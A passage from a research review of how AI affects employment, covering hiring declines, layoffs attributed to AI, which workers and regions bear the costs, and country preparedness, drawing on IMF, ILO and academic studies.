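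No single explanation fits the timing. Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out, but few employers could have reorganised their work around it within weeks. Massenkoff and McCrory found that hiring diverged in 2024, which is a more believable date for an effect of AI. Interest rates fit the start of the decline but fit its continuation into 2026 poorly. Plausibly, higher rates and the end of the pandemic boom started the decline, and AI has contributed more as firms have learned to use it. No study has yet separated these causes well enough to confirm this.

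Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and says claims of harm to particular groups are premature. That is a fair judgement about what caused the decline, but it would be too cautious about whether the decline happened, since it appears in payroll records, government employment records and, less clearly, household surveys.

### How much could the null results miss?

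A study may find no clear effect because AI has eliminated few jobs, or because the data are too rough to detect the losses. Meng and Chen tried to work out which. They started with surveys in which employed Americans reported how much they use generative AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, workers used it for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of work hours and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours.

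If employers had turned every saved hour into lower employment, which Meng and Chen call full conversion, an economy of 160 million jobs would have lost the equivalent of roughly 2.2 to 3.5 million. Nobody proposes that this has happened, and the Danish workers mostly used their saved time for other tasks. The extreme case is useful for judging studies, because a study that can't rule out a loss this large can't rule out a smaller one either.

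Meng and Chen recalculated the Budget Lab's comparison between more and less exposed occupations. They estimate that employment grew about 1 percent faster in the more exposed group, with a margin of error from about 5 percent slower to 8 percent faster. Full conversion of time savings into job losses would reduce employment in that group by about 4.5 percent relative to the other, if the savings are spread across occupations in line with measured AI use. This figure is larger than the national saving because AI use is concentrated in exposed occupations. The 4.5 percent reduction falls just inside the margin of error, so the data are compatible with both no job losses and full conversion.

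In the survey, people save about 0.36 hours for every hour they spend using AI, and the data are consistent with up to 0.39 hours of lost employment per hour of use. Job losses equal to the time saved would therefore fit the survey, but losses well beyond that would be difficult to reconcile with it.

A second dataset, covering 686 occupations, also could not rule out full conversion. Ruling it out would require a margin of error 51 to 64 percent smaller, which in a simple random sample would take roughly four to eight times as many observations.

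The calculation depends on some doubtful assumptions. Meng and Chen chose several details after seeing results, and the gap between 0.36 and 0.39 is narrow. They also rely on workers to report the time saved, which misses automation that involves no worker, such as an insurer's software settling claims without a clerk. If such automation is widespread, full conversion would mean a larger fall in employment, which the surveys would be more likely to detect.

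The Danish study sets a tighter limit. Young people made up about 8 percent of the staff at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and Meng and Chen infer from the results that AI could have lowered this share by at most a third of a percentage point. If all the lost jobs belonged to young people, a workplace of 1,000 would have lost at most between three and four of its 80 young workers, or about 4.5 percent. Chatbot use was only about 35 percentage points higher at these workplaces than elsewhere, so the effect of going from no users to all users could be nearly three times as large, about 13 percent. Tucker found a similar fall in the United States, but AI use there was also far from universal, so direct replacement at the firms that use AI is unlikely to explain the whole American decline, at least up to the end of 2024.

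Better records of AI use would help as much as larger surveys. Meng and Chen ask the organisations that track employment to report how many hours people in each occupation spend using AI. Researchers now have to infer this from what AI could do or from how people use one company's chatbot.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Announced layoffs are the most visible measure of AI's effect on employment, but the least reliable. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the cuts that US-based employers announce and records the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total for November 2026 at 75,321, up 71 percent from October. Employers attributed 20,992 of these cuts, or 28 percent, to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. From January to November they attributed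 142,393 cuts to AI, 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025. The total since Challenger began tracking the category in 2023 is 214,218.

These are large numbers of people but a tiny part of the labour market. About 60 million Americans leave a job for any reason each year, and the cuts blamed on AI in 2026 equal roughly one in 390 of those departures. Announced cuts are also only plans. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, intends to use automation to cut its supply-chain staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, so some of those jobs could exist for years.

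The count also varies too much from month to month to track the use of AI. Employers blamed AI for only about 1,300 cuts in October and more than sixteen times as many in November, because a few large companies happened to announce cuts that month.

Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reported that total announced job cuts were 41 percent lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier. But the share that employers attributed to AI rose from about 5 percent to 21 percent. AI may have become a more common reason for cuts, or companies may have found that blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming falling sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), published before November's jump, reports a sensible test from Challenger and the data company Lightcast, which is whether the employer's plan names the work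 that AI will change. A company that can't name that work has given little reason to believe that AI is the cause.

November's announcements look somewhat more credible by that test. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said they came from insurers and consumer products makers as well as technology companies, and that these employers were tying automation to long-term plans for how they work.

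The count can also be too low because it omits reductions in hiring, which are the largest change in the payroll data. Employers blamed economic conditions for a third of November's cuts, but some of them may also be using AI to cover the work.

Unemployment benefit claims record job losses regardless of how employers choose to explain them. Hyman and colleagues used claims from California to look for job losses related to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the result as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed occupations. It's an early finding from one state, and it differs from the national payroll data, in which young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave.

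## Which workers bear the cost?

The workers most exposed to AI are often not the ones who would suffer most from losing a job. In the United States, people in highly exposed jobs tend to have savings, broad skills and many other employers nearby. Clerical workers are the main exception, because they are at least as exposed as most professionals but have much less to fall back on. According to the review *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), exposure scores measure what is technically feasible but not how well workers could absorb the loss of a job.

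### Who could cope with losing a job?

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 US occupations for adaptive capacity, meaning workers' ability to cope with job loss and move to other work. Their index has four parts:

- **Savings:** the median worker's wealth minus unsecured debt, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses.
- **Skills:** how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
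- **Density:** how many jobs per square mile there are in the places where its workers live.
- **Age:** the share of its workers who are 55 or older, which lowers the score.

Manning and Aguirre measure each part in standard deviations from the national average, $z$, and give all four equal weight:

$$\frac{z_{\text{savings}} + z_{\text{skills}} + z_{\text{density}} - z_{\text{55+}}}{4}$$

The result is then converted into a ranking, in which a score of 75 means that the average worker in an occupation is better placed than 75 percent of US workers.

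The quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI includes 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million work in occupations in the bottom quarter on that measure. If exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, the figures would be about 18.5 million and 9.3 million.

| Occupation | Tasks exposed to AI | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
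|---|---|---|---|
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 54% | 30 | 229,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries (not legal, medical or executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

The estimate of 6.1 million vulnerable workers depends heavily on the study's method. Office clerks make up two-fifths of the total, and their capacity score of 22 is just below the cut-off of 25, which marks the bottom quarter. Insurance clerks fall just outside it. Raising the cut-off to 30 would add about 1.3 million people, most of them receptionists. In another version of the study, which covers 300 occupations, Manning and Aguirre count only 3.3 million vulnerable workers. The share of highly exposed workers with above-median capacity is a much more reliable finding, because it hardly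 differs between the versions, at 71 and 69 percent.

About 86 percent of the 6.1 million workers are women, as Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*. The 6.1 million workers make up the largest shares of local employment in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and government offices employ many administrative staff. But the differences between places are modest, and in nine out of ten areas these occupations employ between 3.1 and 5.2 percent of workers.

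### A developer and a secretary

Suppose a software developer in San Jose and a university secretary in Laramie lose their jobs in the same week. The developer has $60,000 in savings and spends $6,000 a month, so the money lasts ten months. The secretary has $2,000 and spends $2,500 a month. Leaving aside unemployment benefits, the secretary needs a new job within a month, in a town where the largest employer of secretaries has just cut secretarial jobs.

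Savings help people get through a job search, but they may not lead to a better job. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Card and colleagues in which severance payments worth two months' earnings lengthened people's searches without noticeably raising their later pay. But the displaced clerk in the earlier example incurred almost three quarters of the loss after returning to work. Transferable skills seem more useful than savings for reducing that part of the loss. In a study by Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston, workers whose skills were 10 percentage points more transferable had 1 to 4 percent smaller earnings losses.

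Some programmers are less well placed than this developer. US statistics count "computer programmers" separately from software developers, and computer programmers rank only moderately on adaptive capacity. Manning and Aguirre explain that in some well-paid occupations, specialised skills or an older workforce offset workers' savings. Individuals with the same high score also differ. Manning and colleagues compare a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco, who has worked in several industries, with a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market.

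The index works best when job losses are isolated. A developer's skills may transfer easily to data analysis or product management, but that helps little if AI reduces hiring in all three. The skills measure gives more weight to growing occupations but doesn't account for their exposure to AI, so the index could overstate how safe professionals are.

### Women and men

Women hold most of the clerical jobs that AI could automate. UN News reported that in high-income countries, 9.6 percent of women's jobs are in the ILO's highest exposure level, nearly three times the share for men. Worldwide, the shares are 4.7 percent for women and 2.4 percent for men. In South-East Asia they are 4.8 and 2.3 percent, according to Eco-Business' *Women, young workers to be hardest hit by AI disruption in Asean*. In Thailand and the Philippines, women are three to four times as likely as men to work in the most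 exposed occupations.

The OECD, by contrast, finds that men and women are about equally exposed overall, and that women are under-represented in the most exposed occupations, which include chief executives and IT professionals. As with judges, the disagreement is mostly about whether to count work that overlaps with AI's abilities or work that AI could do alone. The OECD is concerned that women might miss the opportunities AI brings, while the ILO is concerned that they might lose their jobs.

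Finland has enough data to examine both concerns at once. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Finland's Labor Market*, an IMF staff paper, Renault (2026) applied the Fund's exposure and complementarity scores to Finnish workers. The last column below, calculated from the others, gives the share of exposed workers whose jobs have low complementarity, meaning that AI is more likely to replace them than to help them.

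| Finnish workers | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Low exposure | Low-complementarity part of exposed workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39% | 19% | 42% | 33% |
| Women | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| Men | 32% | 18% | 50% | 36% |
| University or other tertiary education | 56% | 26% | 18% | 32% |
| Lower secondary education or less | 19% | 12% | 70% | 39% |
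| Under 30 | 31% | 21% | 48% | 40% |
| Over 50 | 37% | 17% | 46% | 32% |
| Finnish nationals | 40% | 19% | 41% | 32% |
| Immigrants | 25% | 20% | 55% | 44% |
| Private sector | 31% | 23% | 46% | 42% |
| Public sector | 58% | 10% | 32% | 15% |

Three quarters of Finnish women are highly exposed to AI, compared with half of men, but almost the same share of women and men are at risk of displacement. Many exposed women work in teaching or health care, which the IMF classifies as jobs AI is likely to help. The IMF also places software developers and finance professionals in the at-risk group, which raises the share for men. The ILO finds a much wider gap between women and men because its highest exposure level consists largely of clerical work.

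Public employment protects many of these women, but Renault also recommends that the public sector adopt AI faster to cut administrative costs. Secretaries there could then face the same pressure as those in private firms.

### Education, income and country of birth

Finnish graduates are about twice as likely as the least educated workers to be in the risk group, because few people without qualifications hold exposed jobs. Renault therefore describes the risk to less-educated workers as low. Yet in *Labor Market Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Tang (2026) lists less-educated workers, young people, immigrants and IT professionals among those facing the greatest threat in Sweden.

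The two countries may differ, but the choice of denominator could also explain much of the contrast. Among workers in Finland who have an exposed job, the less educated, people under 30 and immigrants are the most likely to be in the risk group, as in Sweden. The second column of figures is more useful to a minister estimating how many people might need help, while the last column is more relevant to someone in an exposed job, such as an immigrant working in an office.

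According to the paper, only 39 percent of Finnish workers are in the group likely to gain from AI, although Renault's summary says that most Finns will benefit. The 42 percent with low exposure may also be affected. Manning and Aguirre point out that if many displaced clerical workers turned to child care, they would change the prospects of people already doing that job, even though AI can do little of it.

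Education also affects how much people lose. Braga, whom Manning and Aguirre cite, found that displaced US workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20 percent of their wages, compared with 3 percent for those who had not finished high school. That would be $16,000 a year on an $80,000 salary and $900 on a $30,000 salary. Athey and colleagues found the opposite in Sweden, where more educated workers had smaller losses. Even when high earners lose more money than low earners, they can suffer less hardship, since workers in AI-exposed occupations tend to have more savings. Of the four parts of the index, savings correlate most strongly with exposure, at 0.59 on a scale from −1 to 1.

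### Beginners and older workers

Older workers may be less likely to lose their jobs to AI, but those who lose them have more trouble finding new ones. In a study by Farber, displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be working again than those aged 35 to 44. Other research cited by Manning and Aguirre found that older workers' earnings losses were more than twice those of younger workers, partly because older people are less likely to retrain, move house or change occupation.

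Experience gives older workers some protection. Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants in the IMF's December 2025 scenario workshop expected licensing rules, unions and political influence to keep many older workers in their jobs if AI spread gradually. The participants also expected younger workers to face more displacement, which fits US payroll data showing a fall in hiring of people in their early twenties. Exposure to AI differs less by age. In Indonesia, 4 percent of workers aged 15 to 24 are in the ILO's highest exposure level, compared with 3.2 percent of older adults, according to Eco-Business.

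Whether younger or older workers lose more over a lifetime depends on how long their earnings stay lower. Suppose a 25-year-old earns 3,000 dollars a year less for the next forty years, and a 58-year-old earns 15,000 less for seven years until retirement. The younger worker loses 120,000 in total and the older one 105,000. If future losses are discounted at 3 percent a year, the older worker loses more, about 93,000 compared with 69,000. Research on displaced young workers is mixed, and Manning and Aguirre cite a recent study by Bartal and colleagues that found the highest costs among the youngest and oldest workers. Manning and Aguirre's main index lowers an occupation's score for having many older workers but not for having many beginners, so its scores may be too high for jobs that young people usually do.

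### Freelancers and informal workers

A freelancer can lose most of their income if clients send fewer jobs or offer less for each one. Neither change counts as a layoff, and freelancers usually get no severance pay.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) cites a study by Demirci and colleagues of a leading online freelancing site. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily automate fell by 21 percent relative to more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators were released.

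Hasan interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh in 2025 about what happened to prices. One said designers had an informal rule against making a logo for less than five dollars, but people were now making them for one, two or three. He first blamed inexperienced freelancers for undercutting each other, then design templates and AI. Another said clients justified lower offers by telling her, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients can bargain this way without using AI, so pay can fall before AI does any of the work.

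Freelancers who use AI can make more logos, but as in the clerks' office, they also need customers to buy more. A designer who charges two dollars instead of five needs two and a half times as many orders to earn the same income. Hasan's sample is small and mostly students, so it illustrates how prices can fall but can't show how common this is.

Freelancers tend to be optimistic about their own prospects. In a survey for *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), 79 percent of online freelancers in Kenya were confident they could move to other work if AI took over part of theirs. In Bangladesh, sixteen of Hasan's interviewees said AI was replacing freelance work, but eleven of them thought it would mainly replace others, such as beginners or people in other fields. This confidence is weak evidence that freelancers could find comparable work.

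Many informal workers are in farming and other jobs with little exposure to AI. According to UN News, the ILO warns that workers with low exposure can still be at risk, because even a small amount of automation can be disruptive where they have little legal protection. Informal workers may also face more competition from displaced formal workers, who often cannot afford to stay unemployed.

### Winners and losers in the same occupation

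Automation can also help some people in an occupation while harming others. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) starts with two US office jobs that computers transformed. Both involved a lot of routine work, but their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, moved in opposite directions.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
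| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Their explanation is that computers took over different parts of each job. Accounting clerks lost simple tasks such as basic bookkeeping, and the problems that remained required training. Since everyone in an occupation has to be able to do all the remaining tasks, fewer people qualified, and those who did earned more. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that needed the most knowledge, such as calculating prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Many more people could then do the job, so employment grew and pay fell.

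Autor and Thompson studied how pay and employment changed in 303 occupations as their tasks changed. They compared official descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They treated a task as more expert if its description used terms that are rare in everyday language and specific to a field. Pay rose and employment fell in occupations that lost simple tasks, while the reverse happened in those that lost expert tasks. Apart from the effect of expertise, occupations tended to grow when they gained tasks and shrink when they lost them.

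An occupation's average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose an office has 60 clerks earning $12 an hour and 40 earning $20, an average of $15.20. If 31 of the lower-paid clerks lose their jobs, the average rises to about $16.60, although nobody who stayed earns more. Autor and Thompson argue that scarcity also raises the pay of those who remain. They acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks may also have fallen because customers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Either way, the people who leave bear a cost that the occupation's average pay doesn't measure.

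In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson apply the argument to AI. If AI handles an insurance office's simple claims and leaves the disputes to clerks, experienced clerks may earn more while beginners struggle to get hired. If AI can settle the disputes and leaves clerks to reassure customers, more people can do the job, and the experienced clerk's knowledge loses its value. The second change has already happened to taxi drivers. Their knowledge of local streets used to set them apart, as Thompson told MIT Sloan, but satellite navigation gave newcomers much the same ability.

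AI has probably taken over some expert tasks and some simple ones. Research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, cited by Hasan, found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 15 percent on average, and that the least experienced gained most. That could open the work to more people and hold down its pay. The fall in hiring of young people into exposed occupations looks more like the loss of simple tasks. Exposure scores can't be used to distinguish the two effects, because they count the tasks AI can do but don't measure how much expertise the remaining tasks need.

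Experts can also lose skills by relying on AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a study of doctors who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found growths in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before they started using AI. Losing skills would hurt workers whose pay depends on expertise, even if they kept their jobs.

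### Workers and owners of capital

Earlier waves of automation widened the gaps in both wages and wealth. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an IMF working paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), uses household data and a model of tasks, and finds that AI could narrow the wage gap while widening the wealth gap.

AI can narrow the gap in wages while widening the gap in total income. In an invented example, a lawyer earns 150,000 dollars a year and has a million in shares, and a cleaner earns 40,000 and has 20,000 in savings. AI takes over some legal work and cuts the lawyer's pay by 10 percent, to 135,000, but the cleaner's pay stays the same. AI also makes firms more profitable, and the annual return on capital rises from 4 to 6 percent. The lawyer loses 15,000 in pay and gains 20,000 from shares, so the lawyer ends up 5,000 better off and the cleaner 400.

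If the lawyer reinvests the returns, the million grows to 1.79 million in ten years instead of 1.48 million, while a cleaner who spends their returns still has 20,000.

The result assumes, among other things, that AI displaces highly paid workers in particular. Rockall and colleagues note that these workers' tasks also appear highly complementary to AI, which could make the workers more productive and raise their pay. If that effect is strong enough, the wage gap may not narrow. The result also assumes that high earners own more capital and so benefit more when its returns rise. The lawyer does, but a newly qualified colleague with student debt would lose pay and gain nothing from the higher returns.

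Unlike models that hold AI adoption fixed, this one also lets firms choose how much AI to adopt. Suppose AI can do 30 percent of any job for 20,000 dollars a year. That share of the work costs a firm 45,000 dollars when a lawyer does it and 12,000 when a cleaner does, so the firm automates only the lawyer's tasks and saves 25,000. Because automating well-paid work saves more, firms adopt much more AI, and the effect on wealth inequality is particularly large.

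Some evidence suggests that the wage gap between US graduates and other workers has begun to narrow. *The Capability Transfer* cites research by Azar, Gine and Sanz-Espín showing that graduates earned about 87 percent more than other workers in 2022 and now earn about 78 percent more (a fall from 0.626 to 0.575 log points). The researchers attribute only 28 percent of the fall to the displacement of tasks in AI-exposed occupations.

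The wealth gap is less certain to widen, because that depends on who receives the cost savings. When competition passes them on to customers as lower prices, as it did in the clerks' office, owners gain little. If a few firms control AI and face little competition, owners keep much more. Participants in the IMF's workshop expected owners of capital to take a large share of the gains. The secretary in Laramie, with 2,000 dollars in savings, would receive an extra 40 dollars a year from the same rise in returns that gave the lawyer 20,000.

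## Which regions and countries bear the cost?

In the United States, employment over the 2010s was weaker in areas where more firms adopted AI, many of which are large cities. Poorer countries have fewer jobs exposed to AI, but also fewer ways to benefit from it and less support for people who lose work. Most of the American evidence predates generative AI, and comparisons between countries rely more on exposure scores and models than on counts of lost jobs.

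Regional studies usually compare local labour markets, which are areas where most people both live and work. In the United States, these are the 722 commuting zones. Comparing areas can reveal losses that studies of firms miss. Jaumotte and colleagues cite French research in which firms that adopted AI were more likely to expand their hiring, but a comparison of areas would also count any jobs lost at those firms' competitors.

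### When employers want new skills

In their January 2026 note, Jaumotte and colleagues studied how areas change when employers start asking for new skills. They used job postings from Brazil, Denmark, Germany, South Africa, the UK and the US, which the data company Lightcast collects from more than 220,000 websites. Lightcast removes duplicates and matches the text of each posting to a list of more than 30,000 skills.

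A skill counts as new if less than 1 percent of the US job postings that listed it between 2010 and 2024 date from 2010 or 2011, after adjusting for growth in the number of postings. For example, if 10,000 postings mentioned Power BI, a program for making charts, and 40 of them dated from the first two years, the share would be 0.4 percent and the skill would count as new. The programming language Python doesn't qualify because too many employers already wanted it in 2010.

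A simple comparison of areas would be misleading. Employers in a booming city may ask for new skills because they are expanding, and the boom would raise wages anyway. Jaumotte and colleagues therefore predicted each area's demand for new skills from its old mix of occupations:

$$\text{predicted demand}_c = \sum_o (\text{employment share})_{c,o} \times (\text{early demand})_o$$

The employment share is the fraction of area $c$'s workforce in occupation $o$ in 2000. Early demand is the share of 2013 job postings for that occupation in California or the UK that already asked for new skills. If early demand is 20 percent for engineers and 2 percent for cooks, an area with 30 engineers and 70 cooks scores 7.4, and one with 10 engineers and 90 cooks scores 3.8. A local boom that began in 2015 can't affect either score because both use earlier data.

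The study then compared how wages and employment changed between 2013 and 2023 in areas with high and low predicted demand, adjusting for differences in education, age and industry. For Germany, it compared 96 regions, but only from 2019 to 2023, and used earlier American job postings to predict demand.

| Effect of 1 percentage point more postings with the skills | US, all new skills | Germany, all new skills | US, AI skills only |
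|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 2.3% higher | 0.9% higher | no clear effect overall |
| Employment | 1.3% higher | no clear effect | no clear effect overall |
| Employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity | not estimated | not estimated | 6.3% lower after five years |

The share of US job postings with new skills rose by 3.3 percentage points over the decade, which implies wages about 7.6 percent higher and employment about 4.3 percent higher, but also an estimated 5.3 percent more residents. An area that started with 100,000 residents and 50,000 jobs would end up with 105,300 residents and 52,150 jobs, so the share of residents in work would slip from 50 to 49.5 percent. Newcomers may hold many of the added jobs. The estimates give no sign that residents became more likely to work, though they are too imprecise to show that residents became less likely to.

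Managers, engineers and others in high-skill occupations gained most. Workers in low-skill occupations also gained, probably because their better-paid neighbours spent more on local services. The effects were smaller, and could be zero, for the white-collar and blue-collar jobs in between, which include clerical work. Clerks may therefore gain little even when new skills make their area more prosperous.

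Areas that already had advantages did better. Wages rose more where eight- and nine-year-olds had scored well in maths, which Jaumotte and colleagues use as a sign of neighbourhood quality. They rose less where strict land-use rules limit building. In the German regions with the weakest unions, new skills were associated with higher wages but lower employment. Where unions were somewhat stronger, employment fared better and wages rose slightly less. The union figures date from the early 1990s, and the regions differ in many other ways, so unions may not be the reason employment fared better.

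### AI skills and the missing clerks

About 5 percent of US job postings called for AI skills in 2025, up from less than 1 percent before 2015. In 2024, half of the postings that called for AI skills required only the ability to use AI tools, and the rest required some ability to build them.

Jaumotte and colleagues tracked employment in each area before and after local employers began asking for these skills, and compared it with areas where demand for them had not yet arrived. New skills unrelated to AI raised total employment, but AI skills did not. In occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, such as clerical work, employment was 6.3 percent lower after five years for each extra percentage point of postings with AI skills. The actual increase was 0.57 points:

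$$6.3 \times 0.57 \approx 3.6 \text{ percent}$$

These occupations make up about 30 percent of employment. An area with 100,000 jobs would therefore have roughly 1,100 fewer clerks and similar workers than a comparable area without the increase. Jobs with high exposure and high complementarity showed no clear change.

This is weaker causal evidence than the result for new skills in general, because it doesn't use early demand elsewhere to predict local demand. Suppose companies in Seattle started hiring machine-learning specialists while moving their back offices to cheaper states. Postings for AI skills would rise and clerk jobs would fall, but neither would have caused the other.

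The results for low-exposure work also raise doubts. Employment in those occupations was 4 to 5 percent lower one year and three years after AI skills arrived, even though AI can do little of that work. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that job losses in other local occupations may have spread to these, for example because laid-off clerks eat out less. A general local slowdown could explain the same pattern. The best argument against that explanation is that the fall in low-exposure work was no longer clear after five years, while the fall in clerical and similar work persisted.

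Pizzinelli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in an earlier analysis. In areas where more firms had adopted AI by 2019, vacancies in exposed jobs grew more slowly over the next four years if the jobs had low complementarity than if they had high complementarity. A gap in adoption as large as the one between Boston and Portland, Oregon, was associated with 2.5 percent lower growth. A general slump would probably have hurt both kinds of job, so the difference between them makes AI a more plausible cause. Remote work is harder to rule out because the pandemic fell in the middle of the period.

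The 3.6 percent mostly reflects older AI that sorts, predicts and recognises, rather than chatbots. The employment data end in 2023, so an area observed five years after AI skills arrived must have had them by 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Generative AI can do far more of a clerk's work, so its effect could be larger. But it also needs fewer specialists, and a firm that buys a finished product may never post a vacancy that mentions AI. In that case, this method would miss the effect.

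### Why AI may hit cities

*The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang 2024), an IMF working paper, measures firms' use of AI rather than the skills they advertise for. It covers 2010 to 2021 and counts five technologies as AI: machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around factories and warehouses. Huang combined each area's mix of industries with the national share of firms in each industry that used these technologies.

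High-scoring areas include San Francisco, Seattle, New York, Boston, Washington and Pittsburgh. Industrial robots are most common in manufacturing, so they hit factory towns hardest. Many of the places hurt by Chinese imports were also factory towns. AI adoption was highest in data processing, followed by computer systems design and publishing, and these industries cluster in big cities. Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2024) used a different measure of AI for 2000 to 2020 and also found that AI affected local employment more through services than through manufacturing.

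In these cities, Huang found the largest losses in manufacturing and in low-skill services, which include shops, restaurants and transport. Middle-skill workers, men, people under 26 and people over 45 also did badly. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that production workers and low-skilled workers lost the most, while employment grew among top earners and in science and technology occupations. Most of the people who lost work were not programmers, which could be partly because warehouse vehicles and factory inspection cameras replace different workers than chatbots do.

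Generative AI may again change which regions are hit hardest, because the vulnerable clerical workers whom Manning and Aguirre identified are most concentrated in college towns and state capitals. A displaced clerk in New York also has far more employers nearby than one in a small college town, so the biggest cities could lose the most jobs without their workers suffering the largest individual losses.

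They may not have much extra time to adapt, either. Jaumotte and colleagues found that new skills that appear first in California now reach many other states within a few months. In the early 2010s the delay was often a year or two.

### Can so few firms cost so many jobs?

Huang's main estimate is that for each additional standard deviation of an area's exposure to AI, the change in the share of working-age people with a job between 2010 and 2021 was 0.976 percentage points lower. This is a large difference, equivalent to 976 fewer people in work in an area with 100,000 people of working age.

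Few firms used AI at the time, however. The paper's results imply that one standard deviation is only about 0.13 percentage points, or 13 extra adopters of a typical AI technology among 10,000 firms. In an area with 3,000 firms, that is four more adopters, with roughly 250 lost jobs for each. The number may be this high partly because adopters can be very large, some firms use only one of the five technologies and so count as less than a whole adopter, and competitors and nearby shops may also cut staff. But the estimate probably also includes the effects of other changes in the same industries, such as cheaper conventional software.

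Huang took several steps to exclude other causes:

- The analysis adjusts for each area's exposure to robots and Chinese imports.
- It predicts American adoption from the industries each area had in 1990 and from the use of AI by European firms, so that a purely American boom or slump should not distort the result.
- Exposure to AI after 2010 does not predict how employment changed between 1980 and 2010, which makes a long local decline an unlikely explanation.

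These checks work well against causes that began before 2010 or affected only the United States, but less well against a cause that began in the 2010s and affected the same industries on both continents. The paper is therefore better evidence that jobs became scarcer in areas with many AI-adopting industries than that AI destroyed a particular number of jobs.

### A local loss can be part of a national gain

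A comparison between areas leaves out anything that affects all of them equally. If AI makes insurance cheaper across the country, people everywhere have more to spend, and employment may rise everywhere. The comparison would show only that employment rose less in the exposed areas.

The table uses invented percentage changes in employment. In both cases, AI reduces employment in the exposed area by 1.5 percent relative to the other area.

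| Case | National effect on both areas | Exposed area | Less exposed area | Gap a study would measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cuts costs a lot | +2.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 | −1.5 |
| AI cuts costs a little | −0.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

A study that measures only the gap can't show which of the two cases occurred. The 3.6 percent figure in Jaumotte and colleagues' note has the same limit because it comes from comparing areas with one another.

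In a revised version of the paper, Huang (2025) used a model of the whole US economy to estimate the national effect. When one more firm in every thousand adopts AI, the national share of people in work changes by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points and wages by between −0.8 and +1.0 percent, depending on how much AI reduces costs. With cost savings of 27 percent, which Huang calls relatively optimistic, the share in work rises by 0.14 points. In the comparison between areas, the same increase in adoption is associated with a fall of about 0.75 points.

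As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation that saves a lot is better for workers than automation that saves little. Even with large savings, exposed areas do worse than the rest. A national gain in jobs does little for homeowners in a city where vacancies are disappearing if they would have to sell their houses to move to where the new jobs are.

### Less exposed and less prepared

Poorer countries look safer by most measures of exposure. A World Bank report estimates that AI threatens about 14.2 percent of jobs in rich economies, more than three times the rate in poorer ones (Kitson, *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows*, 2026). That puts the rate in poorer countries below 5 percent. The same report finds that poorer countries face higher barriers to AI's benefits (China Daily, *AI impacts on developing nations gauged*, 2026).

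The IMF measures some of those barriers with its AI Preparedness Index, which it introduced in the January 2024 staff note that produced the 40 percent figure. The index covers four areas:

- digital infrastructure
- education, skills and labour-market policies
- innovation and economic integration
- regulation and ethics

Jaumotte and colleagues recommend that governments use the AI readiness index to find their weakest area. They also built a separate index of how well a country can supply new skills, based on its graduates, adult literacy and numeracy, and job-related training. The two indexes have a correlation of 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1, so countries that are more ready to adopt AI also tend to be better at supplying new skills.

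A country can be ready to adopt AI without being ready to help the people it displaces. A government could raise its preparedness score by laying fibre-optic cable and passing a data law while laid-off clerks still had no unemployment benefit. Better infrastructure could also speed up displacement, since a bank needs a reliable connection to replace its clerks with software. A high score is a reason to expect more use of AI, and perhaps more growth, but it is a poor guide to who will bear the losses from displacement.

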